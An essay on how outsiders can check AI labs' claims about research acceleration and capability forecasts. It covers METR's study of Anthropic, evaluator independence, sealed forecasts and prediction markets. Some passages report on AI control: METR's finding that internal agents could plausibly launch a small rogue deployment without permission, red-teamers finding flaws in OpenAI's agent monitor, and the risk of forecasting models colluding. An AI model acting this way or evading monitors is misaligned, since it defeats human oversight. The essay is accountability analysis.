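| AI's share of the acceleration | METR's guess of about 80% | METR's reasons for it |
| Obstacles to further acceleration | The conclusion that none is obvious | Details of the bottlenecks METR considered |
| Future models | No forecasts | Forecasts that METR had seen |

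Readers can therefore question the AECI estimate, but they have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. Someone who suspected that the true share was 40% would have no published data to argue from. The missing forecasts would be especially useful because Anthropic made them for its own use, so they would show whether its public forecasts match what its researchers privately expect.

There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it is less likely to have read acceleration into ambiguous data. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's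 work. It also acknowledged that the whole organisation is under pressure, because it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The figures may be embarrassing to Anthropic or useful to a competitor, and outsiders can't tell which. They know the check was dropped only because METR disclosed it.

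Redactions often matter much less than they did here. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, writing for METR on LessWrong, listed what the public version left out. The omissions were details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, none of which had affected METR's conclusions. It is therefore more useful to know whether a conclusion would stand without the hidden material, as METR's readers do in both cases, than to know how much was redacted.

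### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast, because progress also depends on things other than their work. Cotra estimates the researchers' speedup in three steps.

Cotra first separates better algorithms from larger training runs. Suppose a lab normally gains three units of capability a year, two from algorithms and one from training compute. To gain six units with compute still providing one, it needs five from algorithms, 2.5 times as many as before. If algorithms and compute had each provided half of the original gain, algorithmic progress would have to triple. She puts the required increase at about 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

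Her second step separates researchers' labour from the computing power they use for experiments. She assumes that the two are about equally important and combine in a simple way:

algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute doesn't change, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

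The third step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. A lab that moves twice as fast also uses up its easy ideas twice as fast. Before AI helped much, hiring and growing compute offset this and kept progress steady. Suppose a lab needed 1.5 times as much research labour each year to maintain its pace. After a year at double speed, it has used up two years' worth of ideas, so it needs 1.5 times as much labour as normal hiring provides, and AI has to make up the difference. A sevenfold speed-up at the start would have to become about tenfold by the end of the year. Cotra's estimate for today is around ten, which she calls very uncertain.

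She means that it is as if researchers could think, read and talk ten times as fast, and experienced ten days for every day that passed outside. This differs from giving each researcher the output of a ten-person team, because ten people get in each other's way.

The answer varies widely across METR's range of plausible speed-ups. The table below applies the first two steps, with algorithms providing two thirds of normal progress and AI causing 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale.

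| Overall speed-up | AI's part of it | Speed-up in algorithmic progress from AI | Speed-up in labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 2.11 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 3.11 | 9.7 |

The assumption that labour and compute matter equally is just as important. The square root gives labour an exponent of 0.5, and Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible. For an overall doubling, an exponent of 0.7 lowers the speed-up in labour from 4.5 to 2.9, and 0.3 raises it to 12.

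Cotra notes that her figure of ten "lines up surprisingly well" with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. This is some support, but her calculation could reasonably have produced anything from 2 to well over 12, so it could have agreed with most figures the staff might have reported. Staff may also exaggerate, as Anthropic thought they had when they estimated a fourfold gain in March.

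The estimate is harder to reconcile with Kwa's, which put the gain from coding agents alone at about 2.5 times in the spring. If both are right, either the gain from AI roughly quadrupled in about five months, or much of it now comes from something other than writing code. Both explanations are possible, and the staff's own figure tripled between March and the autumn.

Another possibility is that Anthropic's researchers had more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, not in compute for experiments, and Tadepalli has attributed much of Anthropic's acceleration to research compute. If that is right, researchers' labour would not have had to increase nearly as much. Anthropic could settle the matter with a chart of its experiment compute over time, but it treats that kind of information as commercially sensitive.

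### Who may publish, redact and pay

Outside evaluators negotiate their terms with each lab, and the terms vary widely. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.

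METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very robust against attempts to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

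Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without METR telling the public that it had taken part. A company that disliked what METR was finding could have left this way, so the four that stayed may look better than a group that included any that left. METR also set a high bar for challenging redactions, mentioned them only when it considered them highly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR described all of this itself and stood by its conclusions.

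| Exercise | Could a lab stop publication? | Could it remove material? | Did the lab pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report | Yes, but Anthropic allowed it | Yes, but Anthropic removed nothing | No |
| Four-lab pilot, February to March | Not the joint report, though a lab could withdraw silently beforehand | Yes; METR flagged only highly relevant cases | No |
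| METR's study of Anthropic, August to October | No, apart from redactions | Yes; METR could disclose this and its importance | No, but it gave free model use |
| Accenture's evaluation of Anthropic, announced in September | Not settled | Not settled | Yes |

Over the year METR gained more freedom to publish. In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access comparable to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. However, the study with the deepest access also had the most important redactions, and the freedom to publish a conclusion is worth less if the company can remove the evidence for it.

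Other labs have opened parts of their operations to outsiders. METR's *Updates* page records that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents for misbehaviour, and found several new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. A METR employee had done the same kind of work at Anthropic earlier in the year. METR also lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments. But METR has published no study of the pace of research at OpenAI, Google or Meta as detailed as the one on Anthropic, so outsiders don't know whether their progress has sped up as much. Because Anthropic has been open, its acceleration gets the most attention, while a rival that is moving just as fast but lets no outsiders in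 avoids that attention.

Evaluators' funding is a separate problem. METR is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic does pay the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will also work inside Anthropic. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledges there that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

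A month later, Anthropic listed independence among its criteria for evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which said they should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI and may not want to alarm them. METR has no such business, but it needs labs to keep giving it access, and a lab that dislikes a report can decline the next request.

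### Expert judgement or public evidence

Six weeks before METR published its study, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She was writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where scientists have no settled methods and companies' claims are often too vague to verify. An evaluator who calls a lab's risk "low" is therefore offering an opinion on an open scientific question, whereas an auditor can certify a company's accounts because accountants agree on how to keep them.

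Cotra thinks outsiders should be able to judge evaluators' reasoning for themselves and should have to trust only that the evaluators aren't lying. Published evidence would let companies copy each other's safety methods, since staff at rival labs can't easily exchange such details in private. It would bring in scientists who gain less than lab employees from fast progress. It would also let people tell good evaluators from bad ones, so a lab couldn't get away with choosing a friendly one. She accepts that confidentiality and limited staff time make complete openness impossible.

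Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Its solution is to give evaluators deep access and let them publish reasoned conclusions. This concern is serious for research on the pace of progress. If a report explained which techniques had made Anthropic's research faster, rivals would adopt them, and the report would speed up the progress it was meant to warn about. Secrets can also leak from evaluators. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

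The same redaction protects both the public and Anthropic's lead, and only Anthropic and METR can see how much it serves each purpose. Anthropic's view of what must stay secret has also changed. In October it gave compute and training information as examples of sensitive material, but by early December it had published its loss curve and a rough limit on the compute behind most of its 2026 models. The disclosure was a voluntary sacrifice, but it suggests that at least some information of this kind can be published without disaster.

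Secrecy is easier to defend for methods than for conclusions. A rival could use a description of a new training technique, but could do little with a range for AI's share of the acceleration, or with the number of METR staff who disagreed with the main estimate and their reasons. Anthropic's August report could have put the speed-up at "about two, possibly more" without revealing how the company achieved it. METR read the private version and told the public what the official wording had left out, which is what Anthropic hopes such access will do.

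Cotra's objection is much stronger for the 80%. Evaluators had to weigh ambiguous evidence about cause and effect, and METR says that the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. A second team could examine the same material without first seeing METR's answer. If it arrived at 30%, that would show that the estimate depends heavily on judgement. Agreement would be reassuring as long as the teams didn't share the same assumptions or both depend on Anthropic's goodwill.

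Some checks require the lab to reveal even less. In a mutual privacy arrangement, the evaluator's test questions and the lab's model go into a secure computing environment that neither side can inspect, and only the agreed results come out. This prevents the lab from training on the questions and the evaluator from copying the model. METR's AECI calculation could be done in a similar way. The evaluator would fix the method in advance and the lab would supply scores that nobody else sees, but someone would have to be able to confirm that the scores are genuine. This arrangement would be of little use for studying bottlenecks, because that evidence comes largely from interviews with researchers.

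## Could labs register or seal their forecasts in advance?

METR's readers must trust its account of much of what it saw at Anthropic. A forecast is easier to check than most private evidence because people can later compare it with what happened. The lab only has to record the forecast before anyone can know the outcome, in a way that prevents the lab from changing or hiding it later. It could publish the forecast immediately, or seal it and open it once secrecy no longer matters.

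### Proposals and practice

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their models at every stage, including "before and during training". *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what companies could tell the public or their governments before a large training run begins. The list includes the expected start and end dates, the planned compute, a description of the data, and who will test the model. Companies could also share the capability level they expect and whether the model will come near one of their danger thresholds. Outsiders could check some of these items against each other, because under a scaling law the compute, the data and the expected capability should be consistent. Belfield argues that the burden would be small, since a company planning such a run already has this information.

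A lab can turn an expected capability level into a gradable forecast by adding a probability. But labs make few such forecasts, so building a track record would take years. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan of the research centre GovAI describes a quicker way to test a developer's predictions, using a model that already exists. A regulator reviews the test results a developer has submitted and creates similar tests with more varied inputs. The developer's staff read a description of the new tests and predict whether the model will pass each one, in a monitored setting where they can't run the tests on it. Then someone runs the tests and grades the predictions. Staff who can't predict how their model will do on slightly different tests probably can't predict what it will do when the public uses it.

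Chan suggests that accuracy close to 50% on yes/no questions would be evidence of poor understanding. High accuracy can also be weak evidence of understanding, because if a model passes 36 of 40 tests, someone who answers "yes" every time is right 90% of the time. Chan therefore considers, as one standard, comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute. The developer's lead over that group measures how much its inside knowledge improved its forecasts.

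A lab could produce 40 graded predictions in a day this way, but predicting next week's test of a finished model is a different skill from predicting what AI will do in 2029. Chan also acknowledges that running more tests might be a better use of time, and that people in general may be so bad at these predictions that grading each developer would be pointless.

No frontier lab appears to have published a full forecast of a model's abilities, with probabilities, before training it. OpenAI recorded predictions of GPT-4's coding scores before training ended but released them only with the results. Pachocki predicted "further transformative capabilities" in advance but did not name any. Before its models reach the range of loss he gave, OpenAI could still publish a list of ten tasks that its current models fail, with the probability that the first model in that range will manage each one. That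 would also be the kind of short-range forecast Greenblatt asked for.

There also seems to be no public case of a frontier lab sealing a capability forecast and later opening it. But Anthropic seals thousands of other records with a method that would work for forecasts.

### How to seal a forecast

Cryptographers call the method a commitment. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string, or to find two texts that give the same string.

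1. The lab writes out its forecast, for example "Question 4: 70%".
2. It generates a random number 64 characters long and adds it to the end of the text.
3. It computes the hash of the combined text and publishes only the hash.
4. After the deadline, it publishes the forecast and the random number.
5. Anyone can join the two, compute the hash and compare it with the one the lab published earlier.

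The random number stops people from guessing the forecast. If the lab had hashed only "Question 4: 70%", and forecasts had to be whole percentages, there would be 101 possible texts. A rival could hash them all in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. A sheet with five forecasts has about ten billion possible versions, which a good computer could still try within hours. If each of the 64 random characters can take 16 values, they multiply the number of possibilities by about 10^77, which makes too many to try.

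The random number must also have a fixed length. Otherwise, if the sealed text contained only digits and began with 70, the lab could later claim either that it had forecast 70%, or that it had forecast 7% and the 0 was the start of the random number.

Anthropic uses commitments for security flaws that its models find in open-source software. Publishing a flaw before the maintainers have had time to fix it would help attackers, so Anthropic's public ledger at first shows only a hash and a date. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw, it adds the severity ratings, and when the disclosure window closes, it reveals the project and the type of bug. The ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash and date remain with a note about the withdrawal, so readers can count how often this happens.

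A ledger of forecasts would need more reliable dates than Anthropic's for software bugs. Anthropic takes those dates from its own records, and they can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. That does little harm for a software bug, but a lab could seal a forecast after learning the result and give it an earlier date. The only reliable date is the day outsiders could first see the hash, which an independent archive or a newspaper notice can establish.

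### The perfect answer sheet

A commitment proves that a lab wrote a forecast in time, but not that it wrote only one. Ten yes/no questions have 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a lab could seal every set, wait for the outcomes, and reveal only the set that was entirely correct. Anyone who checked that set against its hash would find that it matched.

The trick also works on a smaller scale. If a lab filled in 20 sheets by tossing a coin for each answer, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one sheet had eight or more right answers.

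A public count of sealed sheets would expose the crude version by showing that the lab had opened only one of 1,024. But a lab that opened one in three could say that the other two were drafts. Requiring the lab to open every sheet would stop the trick. Half of the 1,024 sheets answer "yes" to each question and half answer "no", so the average sheet has five right answers, the same as random guessing would give. The rule still needs the public count, since nobody can demand a sheet they don't know exists.

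The simplest rule is to allow each lab one filing per question, with the lab's name and the question public and only the probability sealed. The register's operator would have to watch for labs that file the opposite answer through a subsidiary. If a lab revises its forecast as evidence arrives, the register can keep every version and score each one for the days it was in force. Someone other than the lab should choose the questions; otherwise the lab will file only on those it can hardly get wrong.

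To encourage labs to open their forecasts, the register could give any unopened forecast a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. A forecast of 90% for something that didn't happen scores 0.81, so opening even that forecast would give the lab a better score than leaving it sealed. A lab might still accept the bad score to avoid an embarrassing headline, or claim to have lost the random number needed to open the forecast. Having a third party hold the contents would prevent both.

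### Public register or escrow?

A lab could publish its forecast openly, or publish a hash of it and keep the contents private. It could also place the forecast in escrow, which means leaving it with a third party to be opened under agreed conditions.

| | Public register | Hash alone | Escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the forecast before the deadline? | Everyone | Only the lab | The holder, and officials if the rules allow |
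| Why can't the lab hide a bad forecast? | Everyone has seen it | It can, at the price of a penalty | The holder opens it |
| Does exaggeration pay straight away? | Yes | No | Only with people who may read it |
| Main weakness | Rivals can read it | It warns nobody in time | The holder may leak it or side with the lab |

Escrow works best together with a published hash, because the holder and the lab then can't quietly agree to change the forecast.

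The holder could be a government body or an outside evaluator, such as the METR team that already works inside Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that a White House accord has advocated similar arrangements across the industry. Evaluators with that much access could compare a sealed forecast with the lab's planning documents and notice if, for example, the lab had filed a 40% chance of success but budgeted as though success were nearly certain.

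Public registration lets people use a forecast while it still matters. A school system or a cyber defence agency gains little from learning in 2029 what a lab expected in 2027. But investors also read public forecasts, so a lab has more reason to distort them than sealed ones.

### What scoring does to bias

Suppose a lab believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*. It gains *g* per unit of *q*, because investors like high numbers, and it loses *s* times its Brier score. Its expected Brier score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), so its expected payoff is

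*gq* − *s*(*q* − *p*)² − *sp*(1 − *p*)

Raising *q* slightly brings in *g* per unit and costs 2*s*(*q* − *p*) per unit. The lab does best where these are equal, which gives

*q* = *p* + *g*/(2*s*)

Suppose a lab would gain *g* = $20 million from reporting 100% instead of 0%, and a Brier score of 1 would cost it $50 million. If the lab believes the probability is 50%, it reports 0.5 + 20/(2 × 50), or 70%. Doubling the penalty halves the exaggeration, so the lab reports 60%. If a lab wants to seem less capable, *g* is negative and its report is too low.

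Readers who know *g* and *s* can subtract the 20 points. In the cheap-talk model this didn't work, because the lab responded to every correction by exaggerating more. Here each extra point of exaggeration brings a larger penalty than the one before, so the lab stays at 20 points even if it knows readers will subtract them.

Subtracting a lab's bias from its forecast fails near the top of the scale, because nobody can report more than 100%. If labs overstate their forecasts by 20 points, a lab that believes 80% and a lab that believes 99% both report 100%. Subtraction also fails if the bias changes from one forecast to the next, as it might shortly before a share sale.

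If readers don't know *g* and *s*, they can estimate the bias from the lab's record by comparing its average stated probability with the share of events that happened. With 100 independent forecasts, the error in this estimate due to chance would typically be up to five percentage points, so readers would easily spot a 20-point bias but could miss a three-point one.

For the largest labs, no realistic penalty would be big enough. A company might be worth $100 billion more if investors were certain it would automate its research by 2028 than if they were certain it wouldn't. Keeping its bias down to five points would then require an *s* of $1 trillion. Reducing *g* is easier, either by asking many small questions that hardly affect the share price or by sealing the forecast so that investors can't respond to it.

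A regulator could also bias forecasts by accident. Chan notes that underestimating a model's abilities may do more harm than overestimating them, but that penalising underestimates more heavily gives developers a reason to overestimate. If a regulator tripled the penalty whenever the predicted event happened, a lab that believed the probability was 50% would minimise its expected penalty by reporting 75%. Chan suggests that regulators could also grade the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalise developers who consistently overestimate.

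Another approach is to have someone other than the lab make the forecast. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that a government agency or other outside body build forecasting systems on several AI models and give them read-only access to each lab's code, training runs and research notes. The systems would estimate the probability of specific disasters over periods of one month to a year, and a high enough probability would trigger regulation. They would run in a secure environment with no outgoing connection and release only the probabilities, plus sealed explanations for the regulator.

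Such a forecaster has no shares to sell, but its forecast depends on what the lab shows it. A lab that wanted a low figure would have to hide evidence instead of adjusting the forecast itself, and Abaluck wants audits and heavy penalties to deter that. The models might also collude, so Abaluck would use models from different sources and not tell labs which ones. Human forecasters would work alongside them until the models proved equally accurate.

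### One filing, scored

Suppose a lab seals five forecasts on January 15, 2027, all with a deadline of December 31. On the same day, a panel of experienced forecasters with only public information gives its own probabilities, which serve as the baseline. The panel can't copy the lab because the lab's figures are sealed. The numbers below are invented.

| Event | Lab | Baseline | Happened? | Lab's score | Baseline's score |
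|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's best model completes 160 of 200 secret programming jobs | 85% | 60% | Yes | 0.0225 | 0.16 |
| It solves half of a new set of research-level mathematics problems | 90% | 70% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| It completes half of 40 week-long research tasks without help | 20% | 50% | No | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Outside evaluators find that it has reached the next cyber danger level | 70% | 40% | No | 0.49 | 0.16 |
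| It at least halves the time the lab's engineers need for a fixed set of tasks | 60% | 30% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Average | | | | 0.1445 | 0.23 |

The lab's average score is 37% better than the baseline's. Its most informative forecast is the 20% for week-long research tasks. A lab that was optimistic about everything would have given a forecast above the panel's 50%, so this one had probably seen its agents do poorly on such tasks. The 70% for the cyber level is its worst forecast, and the evaluators would want to know whether the lab had misread its own tests.

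Five questions are far too few to establish forecasting skill. If the engineers' tasks had taken slightly more than half the time, the lab's average would have been 0.18 and the baseline's 0.15, so the panel would have scored better. A register would need several years of filings, or many labs answering the same questions, before the averages were good evidence of skill.

### When the lab controls the event

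Unlike a meteorologist, a lab can influence the outcome it forecasts, because it decides when to release a model and how to test it. If a question is about the best model on sale by December 31, the lab can make "yes" more likely by hurrying a launch, or "no" more likely by waiting until January.

Abaluck suggests using release dates to check whether evaluators with inside access forecast better than outsiders, because launches happen often. This would mostly test whether the evaluators understand the lab's plans, and much less whether they can predict what AI can do. If a lab correctly forecast its own launch date, that would show only that it kept to its schedule.

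A lab can avoid the problem of timing by making its forecast conditional on a release, as in "if the lab releases a new model this year, the model will complete 160 of the 200 jobs". If the lab releases nothing, the forecast is void. But the lab can then cancel forecasts it expects to miss by withholding the models. Suppose it makes this forecast for ten models, three fall short, and it never releases those three. Its record will show seven successes out of seven, the same result as selective opening, even though the lab opened every filing.

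To prevent this, the question can set a date on which outside evaluators test the lab's strongest model, whether or not it is for sale. The evaluators need enough access to confirm that it is the strongest. The question must also specify the harness, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and the spending limit. GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 99.9% on the same puzzle games depending on such settings, so a forecast that didn't specify them could be judged right or wrong depending on which were chosen. The test should also stay secret, because a lab whose reputation depends on a benchmark result has a strong incentive to train for it.

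Some conditions are worth keeping even though the lab controls them. In Abaluck's template, each question specifies the condition, the event and its required severity, the deadline, the area covered and the part the model must play. The example question is whether an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 without enhanced biological safeguards. If OpenAI adds the safeguards because the forecast probability is high, the question is void. This is the right result, because a warning that leads the company to prevent a disaster shouldn't count as a failed forecast.

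### What happened when heart trials had to register

Medicine offers some evidence on what changes when people have to commit in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on.

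None of the earlier trials had been registered in advance, but all the later ones had, so the researchers running the later trials had declared their main outcome beforehand. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some other outcome related to heart disease. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, nearly half of the later trials might have reported a success, not far below the 57% of earlier trials that did.

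They checked other explanations for the drop. The later trials were about as likely to compare the treatment with a placebo (64%, against 60% before), so tougher comparisons don't explain it. Drug companies had supported or supplied 23 of the 25 later trials, which, if anything, should have made favourable results more common. Unpublished failures probably don't explain it either, because nearly all trials of this size get published.

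Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the change. Every trial after 2000 was registered and none before it was, so the study can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around then. Ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and NHLBI had become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials. The sample is also small. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a 2024 review of 120 very large trials, found that 33 (about 28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome, so 2 out of 25 looks low even for trials where success is uncommon.

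Trial registration is a closer model for AI labs' launch claims than for their forecasts. It fixes which result counts but doesn't require anyone to state a probability, so evidence from trials can't show whether registration makes forecasters better calibrated. A lab could name its main benchmark and settings before it tests a new model. If OpenAI had done this for Astra, readers would have known whether 62.7% or 99.9% was the main result. The heart trials had a public funder that wanted transparency and gave the researchers full access to its records, whereas a lab with something to hide could stay out of a voluntary register.

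### Would registered forecasts help rivals?

The usual objection to sharing such information is that it speeds up competitors, and Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions to METR's study. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Paul Christiano (2023) takes the objection seriously but makes a "wild guess" that the benefits are five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress. He was arguing about test results for existing AI systems, including details of how AI agents work, not forecasts.

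Christiano argues that people who work with these models every day already have a good sense of what they can do, so published results mostly inform officials and others outside the field. He adds that the people most eager to build AI quickly are already limited by chips and trained staff, so more enthusiasm adds little, and that early investment uses up opportunities someone would have taken later. He estimates that speeding up AI agents by one day now would give back about half a day later, when time to prepare is worth more.

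Another of Christiano's reasons now looks weaker. He thought that progress came mainly from larger scale and more efficient models, and did not depend much on researchers knowing exactly what models could do. Kaplan of Anthropic has since said that better algorithms account for more of the recent progress than larger training runs do, so a leaked research insight could now be very valuable. A forecast reveals much less. From "We are 85% sure that our next model will do these jobs", a rival learns that the goal is within reach, and may spend more as a result, but it does not learn how to get there.

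Pachocki judged that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh the competitive disadvantage of publishing OpenAI's losses. Anthropic published its own in reply, which gave OpenAI similar information about a competitor but doesn't prove that openness benefits a lab.

Where publishing a forecast would hurt a lab competitively, delaying publication reduces the harm. Labs' internal models are only two or three months ahead of their released ones, so a sealed forecast about the next model would lose most of its value to rivals within about half a year. The public would get no warning during the delay, so officials would need to read the forecast in escrow. Belfield adds that sharing sensitive plans with the public or a government should not raise competition-law concerns, but sharing them privately among a select group of rivals might.

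Labs could also publish only the average of their forecasts. If three labs put the chance of an automated AI researcher by 2028 at 30%, 60% and 75%, the holder of the forecasts would announce 55%. But each lab could use its own figure to learn about the others. The lab that filed 30% could work out that the other two average 67.5%, and if only two labs took part, each could work out the other's forecast exactly.

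## Can staff forecasts, prediction markets or whistleblowers reveal what labs know?

Even a registered or sealed forecast comes from a lab's management, and the staff may expect something different. Outsiders can find out by surveying staff, watching prediction markets where they might bet, or listening to those who speak out.

### Many answers instead of one

Each employee at a lab sees only part of its work. One engineer might know that the latest training run keeps crashing, another might have watched the new model fix code that the last one couldn't, and someone in sales might have heard that the first test customers were disappointed. Managers should combine this information in an official forecast, but they may never hear the bad news. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) mention the common belief that companies punish employees who report bad news. An anonymous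 survey removes the fear of punishment, and each answer affects the result too little for an employee to promote the company's message by slanting it.

Averaging answers cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but it doesn't fully combine what people know. Suppose three employees each think an event is 50% likely, and then each see a separate piece of evidence that is twice as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Each now says 67%, so the average is also 67%. Someone with all three pieces would multiply the odds by eight and say 89%. Staff have to see and respond to each other's estimates to get closer to that figure, for instance in a second round of the survey or in a market.

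Averaging also does not remove errors that staff have in common. Employees own stock in the same company, chose to work there for similar reasons and hear the same rumours. If the errors of every pair of employees had a correlation of 0.2, the average of 1,000 answers would be only about as accurate as the average of five independent ones.

Evidence from Google suggests that such shared errors occur. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that Google's staff were too optimistic when they bet on company matters, and more so on days when its shares were rising. New recruits tended to be optimistic, and people who sat within a few feet of each other made similar bets.

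### Betting inside Google, Ford and Koch

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens. If a contract costs 40 cents, traders treat the event as about 40% likely. Someone who disagrees can buy if they think it is more likely, or sell if they think it is less likely.

Google opened its internal market to all employees, who bet mostly on the company's quarterly goals, such as how many people would use Gmail or whether a product would be ready on time. For numerical goals, an expert divided the possible results into five ranges that seemed equally likely, and staff traded a contract on each. Ford admitted only staff with relevant expertise, who bet on weekly car sales and on which new features focus groups would like. The third company was the conglomerate Koch Industries, called "Firm X" in the published version of the study, *Corporate Prediction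 Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015).

Ford's prediction market forecast sales with a mean squared error 25% lower than that of the company's experts, so its typical error was about 13% smaller. If the two methods were equally accurate, a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Google and Koch had no official forecasts for comparison. Their markets did better than the ranges set by experts, but that was an easier test because those experts were trying to design a fair bet, not predict the result.

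In Google's prediction markets, people working on a project and their friends made 10% of the trades about it. They tended to bet on success and broke even on average. Long-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money. A lab might therefore learn more from experienced engineers across the company than from the team training its next model. The optimism in Google's markets faded over time, as skilled traders bet against it and weaker ones dropped out.

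Google's staff were also willing to contradict their managers. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and staff trading in the prediction market had given the goal poor odds. An executive joked at a company meeting about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Google then changed its plans for the post and filled it that quarter.

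These markets dealt with sales, deadlines and product quality, which are probably easier to predict than research breakthroughs. Google's market covered a little over 60% of the company's goals, and some were left out because too few people were allowed to know about them. At a frontier lab, the secret projects would often be the ones outsiders most wanted to know about.

The companies discontinued the markets even though they were accurate. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out the closures in reply to praise for the study, according to the blog Information Transfer Economics (2015). Google has since started a new market, according to *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021).

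### How a secret gets into a price

On public markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, strangers trade contracts on events that can include a model's release date or its score on a benchmark. Prices can reflect information that nobody has announced. Collins's *Prediction markets* cites a 1984 study which found that orange juice futures prices often predicted Florida's weather better than the official forecasts did.

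Suppose a contract pays $1 if a lab's next model scores at least 80% on a certain benchmark by June 30. It last traded at 40 cents, and one employee also puts the chance at about 40%. The employee then sees an internal test result that is 4.5 times as likely if the model will reach 80% as if it won't. This raises the employee's odds from 2:3 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. Other traders are offering to sell the contract at the following prices.

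| Price of a contract | Number on offer | Cost of buying them all | Employee's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 cents | 4,000 | $1,800 | $1,200 |
| 55 cents | 4,000 | $2,200 | $800 |
| 65 cents | 4,000 | $2,600 | $400 |
| 75 cents | 4,000 | $3,000 | $0 |

The employee buys every contract priced below 75 cents, paying $6,600 for 12,000 of them. The employee makes $5,400 if the model reaches 80% and loses the $6,600 if it doesn't. The cheapest contract left costs 75 cents, so the market price now implies a probability of about 75%, although nobody else has seen the test result. An employee with only $1,800 to spend would have moved the price to 55 cents.

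Someone who only wanted the lab to look strong could have pushed up the price in the same way. Cowgill and Zitzewitz point out that when people appeared to manipulate public markets in the past, other traders bet against them and reduced the effect. This correction may be weaker when the market is about a lab's secret, because most people who know the price is wrong are employees who aren't allowed to trade.

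### Bets on company secrets

In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*). OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the bets.

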